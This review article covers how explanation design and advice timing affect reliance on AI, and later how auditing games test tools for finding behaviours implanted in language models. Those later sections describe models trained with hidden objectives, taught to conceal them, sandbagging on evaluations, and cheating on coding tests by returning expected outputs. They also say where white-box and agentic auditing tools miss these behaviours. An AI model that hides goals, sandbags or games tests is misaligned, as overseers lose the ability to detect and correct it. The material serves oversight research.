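The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people with no AI still did much better. People's overall accuracy with the forcing designs was also little better than when the advice was shown immediately. A gain of 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals that the AI got wrong should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, but it rose by only one. This implies that people became roughly five points less accurate when the AI was right. Forcing would therefore be most useful where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

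The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show which timing works best.

Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Their evidence is mainly that participants who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use the system, did worse when the AI was wrong. Part of this correlation may come from people who trust AI whatever the design. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the immediate ones but were, on average, about as willing to use them (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale). Neither this difference nor the one in trust was statistically significant.

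The benefits also depended on *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both high and low scorers pick the right ingredient. But only high scorers improved significantly at the whole task, which included choosing a substitute. Their success rate on the whole task rose from 2% to 11%, while low scorers went from 3% to 6%.

### Changing one's mind after seeing the AI's answer

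People can still give up a right answer when they decide before seeing the AI's advice. In *Engaging with AI*, 108 participants each answered 20 questions about choosing meals to manage diabetes. For each question, they answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer, and finally received one kind of extra support, such as a written explanation or the AI's confidence.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer 94 times out of 203. When it was right, people who had been wrong corrected themselves 200 times out of 481. Overall, the suggestions raised the share of right answers from 65% to 68%, while the AI alone was right about 78% of the time. Everyone answered on their own before seeing the AI's suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen it first.

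The effect of the extra support is hard to judge because each kind was tested with only 18 participants and the paper is inconsistent about which kinds improved accuracy. Its results section reports a significant gain from visual explanations, but its discussion reports a gain from written explanations and no significant gain from visual ones. This casts doubt on the apparent finding that written explanations worked better. Both sections report that showing the AI's confidence helped.

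Support may also come too late to affect a person's decision. One participant, who was asked to rate their own confidence and the AI's as an extra step, wrote, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase".

### Marks on request in mammography

Researchers have also studied timing with medical specialists. *Who Goes First?* (2022) examined how the order of human and AI work influences veterinary radiologists' decisions in clinical imaging. Samulski and colleagues tested advice on request in breast cancer screening in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010).

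Detection software for mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) traditionally marks every area it classifies as suspicious, after the reader has finished looking. The marks draw attention to cancers that the reader may have overlooked. But readers often see a cancer and wrongly judge it harmless, and a mark gives them little help with that judgement. Many marks are also false alarms.

Samulski and colleagues built a workstation that displayed the software's findings only for areas that readers clicked on. Each finding appeared with an outline and a score for how likely it was to be cancer. Readers therefore had to find a suspicious area themselves before they could get advice about it.

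Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms read 120 cases with and without the software. Forty cases contained a cancer that doctors had missed at the original screening. On average, readers located 25.1% of these cancers without the software and 34.8% with it (p = 0.012), while wrongly flagging at most 10% of healthy cases. Reading time hardly changed, at about 85 seconds per case.

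Most of this gain came from the non-radiologists, who improved from 25.2% to 39.2%. The radiologists improved from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four did worse with the software. They might have gained more from a simple formula, since averaging the scores of their unaided findings with the software's scores gave 32.7%. With only four radiologists, these differences are very uncertain.

On average, readers never clicked on about half of the software's 546 false alarms. They also did not click on 5 of its 41 marks on real cancers. The design spared them many distractions, but it could not help with cancers they had not noticed.

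No group in this experiment saw automatic marks, but Samulski and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment with a similar design found no significant benefit from them when readers had little training. That suggests marks on request are more helpful, though testing both kinds of marks with the same readers would give stronger evidence. Readers without the software had no AI advice, so the gain reflects the advice as well as its timing.

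### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023 the AI researcher Tim Miller proposed a design called *evaluative AI*, in which the system narrows the choice to the most plausible options and offers evidence for and against each, instead of recommending an answer. The user decides which options to explore. For example, the system might tell a doctor that diseases A and C are the most likely, and then provide the evidence on either one when the doctor asks. Miller argues that this suits the way people make decisions, which is to narrow down the options and then weigh their pros and cons.

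Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the part of the proposal that concerns evidence. 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. Kornowicz produced the evidence with SHAP, sorting the features into those that raised the AI's estimate and those that lowered it. Participants saw this evidence as bar charts with a written description.

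The experiment scored these estimates with the *Brier score*, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the estimated probability and *o* is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, and the AI alone scored 0.178.

| What participants received | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
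| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Evaluative AI had the worst average score, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). Each participant made only four estimates, so individual scores depended heavily on luck. However, people took significantly longer with evidence than with no AI or with only a recommendation.

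Fok and Weld's argument offers one reason why the evidence didn't help. SHAP scores describe what influenced the AI's estimate, but they don't let people verify that the person earned more than the median.

Kornowicz contrasts the result with an experiment by Le and colleagues, in which evidence without a recommendation improved decisions and took no extra time. Le's participants classified house prices as low, medium or high using only six features, and some of the evidence was on the screen from the start. Weighing the evidence probably took less effort than in Kornowicz's experiment, which would fit the cost-benefit account, but the two studies also differed in their tasks and payments. Neither study fully tests Miller's idea, which he intended for infrequent decisions with higher stakes. People who make such decisions usually know the subject better than Kornowicz's participants did.

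### How many people open an explanation

A design that offers explanations on request can only help people who ask for them. In Kornowicz's evaluative AI group, 57 of the 91 participants (63%) opened all the evidence in every round. Most people who opened it clicked on the evidence for and the evidence against a few seconds apart, so a click does not show that they read either carefully.

Fewer people may open explanations when they are busy with another task. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, studied software that teaches students to solve a type of logic problem, gives them hints and, on request, explains why it chose each hint. Only 7 of 16 students opened an explanation, and 3 went beyond the first page. The researchers chose students with low scores for need for cognition and conscientiousness because earlier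 work suggested that they would benefit from explanations but tended to neglect them. Other students would probably open more explanations.

Another 20 students with similarly low scores used a version that automatically showed the first page of the explanation beside each hint. If they tried to close it too soon, a message described the value of reading it and asked whether they still wanted to close it. Fourteen students went beyond the first page. The full group averaged 34 seconds per hint on explanations, compared with 7 seconds in the other group, and learned more. The researchers introduced the automatic page and the message together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

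Students also paid less attention with repetition. They typically looked at the first page for 5 to 40 seconds each of the first three times. From the fourth time to the sixth, they looked for at most 5 seconds, and sometimes for less than one.

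## Interactive, conversational and written explanations

A loan officer who has read the five SHAP scores may want to know something they don't show, such as whether the applicant would pass with a smaller loan. With an *interactive* explanation, the officer can find out by editing the loan amount and seeing how the risk score changes, asking for more counterfactuals, or typing a follow-up question to a chatbot, depending on the interface.

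### Control and extra information

Interactivity lets users control what the system explains, and it usually gives them more information. Suppose one group of officers sees a fixed list of scores for each applicant, while another can also edit the application and see the new risk score. An officer who tries ten edits sees the model's output for ten more applications. If the second group becomes better at predicting the model, the reason could be that they chose the edits or only that they saw more results, in which case a printed list of those results might have helped just as much.

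Simply comparing static and interactive versions can't separate these two causes. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* that many earlier studies have this problem, and their summary of those studies shows mixed results. Cheng and colleagues (2019) let people adjust explanations of a student-admissions model with sliders. People understood the model better than with a static version, both by their own account and when tested, but took longer. Bove and colleagues (2022) found that an interactive insurance interface increased satisfaction but not tested understanding. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) found that people with interactive explanations did no better than the AI alone, though they rated the help from some models as more useful.

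Extra information could account for part of this pattern. Cheng's sliders produced new explanations, whereas Bove's interface mostly ranked and displayed the relevant features. In a later loan experiment by Bove and colleagues, people who explored several counterfactuals understood the model better than people who saw one.

### Equal information, different control

Kölmel and colleagues designed their experiment to vary participants' control while giving everyone access to equivalent information. They asked 64 students in technical subjects to work out how a classifier made its decisions. The classifier used five features, A to E, to predict whether a sixth, F, was 0 or 1. The letters had no meaning, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. In the data, only A, B and C affected F.

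Participants had 30 minutes to explore ten cases. Each time they clicked a button, the software generated ten counterfactuals for the chosen case. It searched for changes that reversed the prediction while keeping this total small:

Σ *wᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *oᵢ*| / *rᵢ*

Here *oᵢ* is the original value of feature *i*, *xᵢ* is its new value and *rᵢ* is its range. The weight *wᵢ* sets the penalty for changing the feature, so features with large weights tend to stay the same in the counterfactuals.

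The *fixed* group received counterfactuals with equal weights throughout. For the *randomised* group, the software chose new weights at every click and had a 15% chance of excluding each feature. The *user-controlled* group set the weights with sliders and could choose which features to exclude. Everyone could generate as many counterfactuals as they liked.

| Average result | Fixed | Randomised | User-controlled |
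|---|---|---|---|
| Cases selected plus sets generated | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |

The test covered which features influenced F, how the model would classify new cases, and which change would reverse a prediction. Having control changed what people did and made the task more frustrating, but neither tested understanding nor satisfaction differed significantly between the groups. Kölmel and colleagues had expected the randomised group to do best on both.

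The user-controlled group excluded 33% of features, compared with 14% in the randomised group. Kölmel and colleagues think people did this to simplify the task. The sliders may also have been confusing, because the paper gives two conflicting accounts of which direction made a feature more likely to change. If the tutorial was equally unclear, that could explain some of the frustration.

### What 64 participants can rule out

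With 21 or 22 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference in understanding only if the true difference was at least about 1.3 points. The user-controlled group scored 0.3 points lower than the fixed group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points lower to 0.6 points higher. The results therefore count against a gain of a full point from user control, but a gain of half a point is still plausible.

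The comparison with the randomised group better tests the effect of control, because both groups saw counterfactuals with varying weights. However, its estimate is no more precise, with an interval from about 1.3 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

All three groups scored between seven and eight out of ten, which left little room for improvement. A model with only five inputs may be too easy for control over the counterfactuals to matter. The groups also had equal access to information but may not have seen the same amount of it. A stricter experiment would record the counterfactuals one person generated and show the same sequence to someone who had no control.

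### Chatbots and dashboards

A chatbot could make control less of a burden by letting users ask questions instead of setting sliders. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared several ways of presenting the same five kinds of explanation, which included SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a tool for testing changes to an application.

The 306 participants each judged ten loan applications. They made a first decision alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group, the AI-only comparison, saw only the advice. Another could open explanations from tabs on a dashboard. A third used a scripted chatbot with buttons and menus, and a fourth could type any question to a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4.

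| Average result | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Language-model chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Minutes spent on the study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 62 |

People with any of these explanation interfaces followed the AI's advice more often, including when it was wrong. Gains on some applications offset losses on others, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Users of the language-model chatbot overrelied on the AI the most. When the AI gave wrong advice, chatbot users who had started with the right answer kept it significantly less often than dashboard users did. Chatbot users were also worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying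 the features that most influenced the AI's advice.

According to the paper's abstract, chatbots led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the tests showed no significant advantage on either measure. A fifth group used a scripted chatbot that compared the AI's reasons with the three features participants had considered most important. This design, which drew on Miller's proposal for evaluative AI, did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with the ordinary scripted chatbot.

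He and colleagues used the same explanation methods across the interfaces, but the language-model chatbot also added its own commentary, and its users spent nearly twice as long on the study as dashboard users. The commentary, tiredness or the conversation itself could have caused the extra overreliance. The researchers added the chatbot group after registering their plans for the others, so its results need a follow-up test.

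### The illusion of explanatory depth

He et al. suggest that interactive interfaces made people think they understood the AI better than they did. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002, when they found that people overestimate how well they understand things such as zips. In the usual test, people rate their understanding of something, try to write out how it works, and then rate themselves again. Their ratings tend to fall once they discover what they can't explain.

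The loan experiment didn't include this test. It found that people who felt they understood the AI, or who trusted it, also tended to overrely on it. That fits the illusion, but the same correlation would appear if some people were inclined to trust AI from the start.

Kölmel et al. use the same illusion to explain nearly the opposite result. In their experiment, the group with the fewest controls felt it understood the model best, although it scored about the same as the other groups. They suggest that seeing less of a system can make it seem simpler than it is, whereas He et al. attribute the illusion to richer interfaces. Both explanations could be right, since people might feel reassured by a chatbot's fluent answers but realize how much they don't know when they see a panel of sliders. Measuring the illusion directly in both settings would help settle this.

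Some clinicians also became less sceptical with an interactive interface. In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*, Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026) asked 17 healthcare professionals to judge patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each person used a static interface for three patients and an interactive one for another three. The AI was wrong about one patient in each set.

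The static interface was faster and took less mental effort. Average accuracy was similar, at 72.5% with the static version and 74.5% with the interactive one, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from about −16 to +18 percentage points. With the static version, 65% of participants were appropriately sceptical of the wrong prediction, compared with 47% with the interactive version.

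The whole drop came from people with less intensive-care experience, whose rate fell from 50% to 20%. The rate among those with more experience was 86% with both interfaces. The group was small, so the overall drop amounts to three people. Only the static interface included a written clinical interpretation, so the result can't show that control itself reduced scepticism.

### Written rationales

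A language model can also write a paragraph defending its recommendation. It generates this *rationale* the same way it generates the recommendation, as plausible text, so the rationale may not describe how the recommendation came about. A SHAP score, by contrast, comes from a separate analysis of what the model computed.

Researchers from Harvard, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, tested such rationales in a real competition. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 proposals for improving access to healthcare, deciding whether each was good enough to reach the next round. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

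Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. When the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds, adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the advice. When the grounds were a matter of judgement, they followed it 12 percentage points more often with a rationale. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts.

A conference version of the research, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3,002 screening decisions, including their quality. Screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations than without AI, but adding rationales brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the newest version of the paper found that screeners given rationales more often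 followed wrong advice to reject a proposal and less often overruled the AI when it was mistaken.

A rejection counted as "wrong" if an independent expert panel disagreed with it. That is a reasonable standard for a first screening, but it doesn't show which proposals would have succeeded.

Mouse-tracking data suggest that some screeners used the rationales to check the AI. Those who clicked more on the AI's factual reasons for rejection were more likely to overrule the AI, especially when they had a rationale. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can verify them, since a screener can look up a factual claim in the proposal. But screeners who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more while looking for support for their own view.

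Follow-up questions may not solve the problem. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes research in which professionals questioned a language model's output and received more arguments for accepting it.

Experienced people can also adopt an AI's reasoning without recognising how much it influenced them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of several decisions, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made an honest case for it. Participants chose the agent's option on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. These decisions had no right answer, so this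 isn't overreliance in the usual sense. The agent also helped carry out the analysis, so some participants may have accepted its preference because that was easier, regardless of its arguments.

Expertise seems to protect users from AI errors more in some tasks than in others. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin-cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to AI help even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch the errors. A clinician looking at a photograph has independent evidence to check the AI's answer against.

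### Narratives built from feature scores

A language model can also turn SHAP scores into prose. The resulting *narrative* has a firmer basis than a free-standing rationale because it describes the output of an interpretability method. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether such narratives improve decisions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives about a model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity consumption, covering 60 weeks. In an earlier study, narratives produced this way scored more than 4 out of 5 for quality.

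The same two language models then replaced human readers and made 2,730 judgements across five experiments, with and without the narratives. In each comparison below, both conditions included the SHAP scores.

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how changed inputs would affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
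| Judge the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the third task, the narratives appeared only with the five earlier weeks. The differences in the first three rows were not statistically significant, but the experiments were too small to rule out a useful benefit.

The fall from 30% to 15% was significant. To create unreliable forecasts, the researchers corrupted the past consumption figures so that consumption looked unusually low in winter and unusually high in summer. The narratives accurately described how the model used those figures, which made the bad forecasts sound reasonable.

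The remaining experiment used placebo explanations, which were narratives written about a different week. Accuracy at judging the size of the error was 45.0% with no narrative, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo. Average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5, respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. The evidence for this is thin, because the placebo's effect on confidence narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

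Using language models as judges also limits what the study can show about people. Narratives are meant to help readers who struggle with a list of SHAP scores. Many data scientists misread SHAP plots in the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, but a language model can process the numbers directly, so it may gain little from prose. A model's confidence rating also doesn't measure human trust. The two models that judged the narratives had also written them, and both are now old. Lukassen and colleagues think fluent text might mislead people even more easily, but they acknowledge that only a study with human participants could establish this.

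### When users have a hypothesis to test

Interaction is most promising when users already have a specific question about the model. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that people may need a hypothesis before they can make good use of controls. In their experiment, a participant who suspected that feature D had no effect could exclude A, B, C and E, leaving only D free to change, and then ask for counterfactuals. If the software found none, changing D alone could not reverse that prediction. With a 15% chance of excluding each feature, random settings would exclude those four but not D with probability 0.15⁴ × 0.85, or about once in 2,300 clicks.

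The user-controlled group had this option and still did no better at identifying which features mattered. But the features were labelled with meaningless letters, so participants had little reason to suspect any one of them. The click records also don't show whether participants excluded features to test an idea or to reduce clutter.

A bank's analyst might have a specific suspicion, for example that a lending model treats an applicant's postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. The analyst can change the postcode, keep everything else the same, and see whether the risk score moves. Repeating this for a few hundred applicants would show how widespread the effect is, which SHAP scores for one applicant can't do. A designer who doesn't know about the suspicion can't prepare the right static display for it. Data scientists and the people and AI agents who audit language models often work this way,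 finding new cases and revising their ideas about the model as they go.

Kölmel and colleagues recommend starting from sensible default settings and telling users what each control can help them test. The clinicians in the sepsis study independently proposed combining the two interfaces, and the researchers recommend a simple static display with interactive features available when needed. Neither team tested its recommendations.

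Some users may prefer not to know what an explanation would reveal. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and could request an AI's predictions and explanations. Some explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, and participants who saw this were more likely to overrule the AI. But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they requested the predictions and avoided the explanations.

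## How tool design affects audits of language models

People who audit a large language model often start without a specific suspicion. An analyst who suspects that a bank's lending model relies on postcodes can change a postcode and see whether the score changes. Auditors of a language model have to find out whether it does something its developers didn't intend, such as flattering users or favouring one country in discussions of policy, and the model can talk about almost anything. Interpretability methods may give them a lead, but somebody still has to use it to work out the right question to ask.

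Researchers use *auditing games* to test how well audits work. One team trains a behaviour into a model, called the *target*. Investigators, who may be people or AI agents, aren't told what this *implanted behaviour* is and try to find it with a given set of tools. Because the first team knows the answer, it can score the investigators and compare sets of tools.

### What the tools return

Suppose a bank uses a model to summarise letters, and the model tends to leave out complaints about the bank. An auditor with ordinary chat access can send it letters and read the summaries. White-box tools also give the auditor information from the model's activations, or change those activations.

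A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few *features*, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept:

*a* ≈ *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*

Here *a* is the activation, *b* is a constant, *dᵢ* is the pattern for feature *i*, and *fᵢ* is how strongly that feature is active (zero for nearly all features). The auditor normally sees a list of labels for the active features. For a letter of complaint, the list might contain "customer dissatisfaction" and "formal correspondence", along with dozens of labels unrelated to the problem.

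An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It answers in sentences, such as "the model is considering how to phrase criticism of a company". These are easier to read than a list of labels, but they can sound plausible and still be false.

*Steering* changes the activations while the target is writing:

*a*′ = *a* + *c*(*a*₊ − *a*₋)

The researcher records *a*₊ and *a*₋ from two contrasting texts, such as an honest and a dishonest answer, and chooses the strength *c*. The auditor gets an ordinary summary and a steered one. If only the steered summary mentions the complaint, that is a clue, but steering can also produce differences unrelated to the target's usual behaviour.

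### Games with human investigators

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams of researchers the same version of Claude, the company's language model. It had been trained with the hidden objective of pleasing *reward models*, the systems that grade an AI's answers during training. It had learned 52 fictional biases of these graders, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams could use Claude's weights (the numbers that define the model) and samples of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send Claude messages and did not find the objective, despite extensive efforts.

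Access clearly helped, but the three successful teams had both weights and training data, so their success doesn't show how much either contributed. Only one team had restricted access, so skill and luck could also have affected the result. *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, a summary from the United Nations University, describes how SAE features led auditors to training documents about the graders' biases. Searching the training data by meaning had missed these documents in some cases but worked as well as the SAE in others.

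A later replication shows how an auditor might overlook a useful feature. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained an openly available model in a similar way and examined it with a standard SAE. One feature was active when the target exploited a grader's bias, whether by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. But in the original model, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, so an auditor who relied on a label based on that text could easily have ignored it. The researchers were unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team.

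*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could recognise *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests of its abilities. Two of the five target models sandbagged and three were harmless. Using black-box methods and detectors that look for signs of deception in activations, the investigators classified one of the five correctly. This score is compatible with guessing, since someone flipping a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time. The investigators classified two correctly after they gained permission to train the models further. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the game, reported that SAEs and deception detectors of this kind were useful but fragile and easily confused.

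### AI agents as investigators

Few people have the expertise to play an auditing game, and those who do can't repeat it once they know the answer. An AI agent can start fresh as many times as researchers like, so in 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the Marks game to an agent with tools for chatting with the target model, searching its training data and reading its activations.

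A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions and often got stuck on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in a further investigation, the success rate rose to 42%. The extra runs used more computation, so better organisation doesn't account for the whole gain. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were important for success.

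The researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so it might do worse on a new one. It also sometimes lost track of its progress in long investigations in ways that a person would not. A tool that helps such an agent may therefore be more or less useful to people than it is to the agent.

### The AuditBench experiment

Testing tools on a single target can't show which ones work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 targets, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one target gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

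The researchers implanted each behaviour by training some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained every target not to disclose its behaviour when asked, using either a milder or a stronger method. The 14 behaviours, two implanting methods and two concealment methods give 56 targets.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions. The researchers compared 13 configurations, consisting of chat alone and chat with each of 12 other tools. In each audit, the agent worked until it had written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), not counting what the tools returned. It then listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the implanted behaviour. Having ten guesses makes the task easier than naming the behaviour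 outright. With 16 runs for each combination of target and configuration, the design requires 11,648 audits.

Chat alone has the same role here as the AI-only comparison in experiments with people, because it shows how much each tool adds.

Three of the tools draw text from the target in unusual ways. *Prefilling* starts the target's answer with words the agent chooses. *User sampling* has the target write the user's next message. *Text completion* has the target continue raw text outside any conversation.

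The agent received each of these tools in two versions. With the plain version, it had to think of and submit every input itself. With the *scaffolded* version, it could give a short hint, and an auxiliary model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, ran the target on all of them, and returned the inputs and outputs together.

| Tools available to the agent | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
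| Chat and a plain sampling tool | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The plain tools brought no benefit, although they gave access to the target in the same three ways as the scaffolded ones.

The gain depended heavily on the target's training. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained targets with milder concealment training, and in 82.6% of those with stronger concealment training. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of audits of conversation-trained targets. Chat alone succeeded in about 34% of audits of the easier half of those targets, so text completion probably gave little or no advantage on conversation-trained targets. A target trained on documents about itself may write something similar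 when given a document to continue, which would explain why text completion worked so well on document-trained targets.

The hardest targets were trained on conversations and had stronger concealment. On these targets, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone.

### When white-box tools helped

AuditBench included five white-box tools: SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the *logit lens*, which shows the words a model would predict if it stopped partway through its computation. Their average effect varied similarly.

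| How the researchers trained the target | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|
| Documents, milder concealment | 46.9% compared with 40.2% |
| Conversations, milder concealment | About 34% in both cases |
| Documents, stronger concealment | 3.5 percentage points lower |
| Conversations, stronger concealment | 3.8 percentage points lower |

The two drops may be due to chance. Each row contains 14 targets, so the rate for chat alone comes from 224 audits and could have a standard error of up to about three percentage points. The gain in the top row is more convincing, but those targets were the easiest to audit overall.

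*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers train the target model, and that SAEs provide little valid signal. It is also unclear whether results on implanted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise on their own.

The five tools also differed in how much they helped. Activation oracles beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Steering the target towards the way it writes after a revealing prefill also beat chat alone on 8. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of target. Steering towards honesty hurt performance, with a success rate of 22.3% across all targets.

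Even a tool that performed poorly on average could help the agent find a particular behaviour. One document-trained target expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, where features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

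Scaffolded user sampling was useful for auditing the target that favoured Anthropic's researchers, while none of the white-box tools were. It helped in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained version and 14 of 16 on a conversation-trained version. When the target wrote messages as a user, the user was often someone who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tried introducing itself as staff from different AI companies and found the favouritism. Without the tool, an agent would be unlikely to guess that the behaviour appears when users say they work at Anthropic.

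### Why useful evidence often went to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. For example, they gave a language model a tool's output and a description of the true behaviour, and asked whether the output was strong evidence for that behaviour. Several tools that did well in these tests failed to improve the agent's audits. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and describe three reasons for it.

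The agent often didn't use a tool that would have helped. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never called the tool. The agent with plain text completion succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed in document-trained targets. It also used prefilling badly, often making the target begin with words the target would probably have written anyway. In an earlier summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues noted that agents often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. The students in the experiment by Bahel and colleagues likewise left many explanations unopened when they had to ask for them.

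Noisy evidence could also distract agents from a better approach. One tool gave them 50 summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had held with the target. Many of Petri's standard scenarios concern sabotage, which few of the implanted behaviours involved. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only chat. Half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the target had a self-preservation goal.

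The summaries helped with some behaviours. Agents with the summaries recognised a target that gave in to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they recognised a target that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Their overall success rate was 30.9%, below the 35.5% for chat alone.

Honesty steering misled agents more directly, because steered targets often admitted to faults they didn't have and agents spent their time investigating these confessions. On document-trained targets with milder concealment training, honesty steering reduced success by 11 percentage points, while the Petri summaries reduced it by 5.

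In other cases, the agent had good evidence but didn't see what it meant. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers expected by the tests. The SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the behaviour. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never checked for this form of cheating. Another target became much more enthusiastic as conversations went on. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for a tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

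The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers tested the tools alone. A judge that has been told about the cheating can recognise a feature for programming formats as evidence, while an agent has to pick that feature out of a long list and think of cheating unprompted. Sheshadri and colleagues make this distinction, and also ran a test in which a model had to guess the behaviour from a tool's output alone. The inputs also differed for SAEs, since the standalone tests used one question about the target's goal and the agent received features from 50 prompts. Using the same output in both tests would measure the gap more cleanly.

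### What the auxiliary model adds

Scaffolding gave the agent more information as well as a different interface, so the gain isn't clear evidence for better interface design. The way of drawing text from the target stayed the same, but a single call to the auxiliary model could return 100 responses from the target, none of which counted towards the agent's 25,000 tokens. To see as many with the plain tool, the agent would have had to write 100 inputs and use up much of its allowance. Unequal information also made it hard to isolate the effect of user control in studies of interactive explanations.

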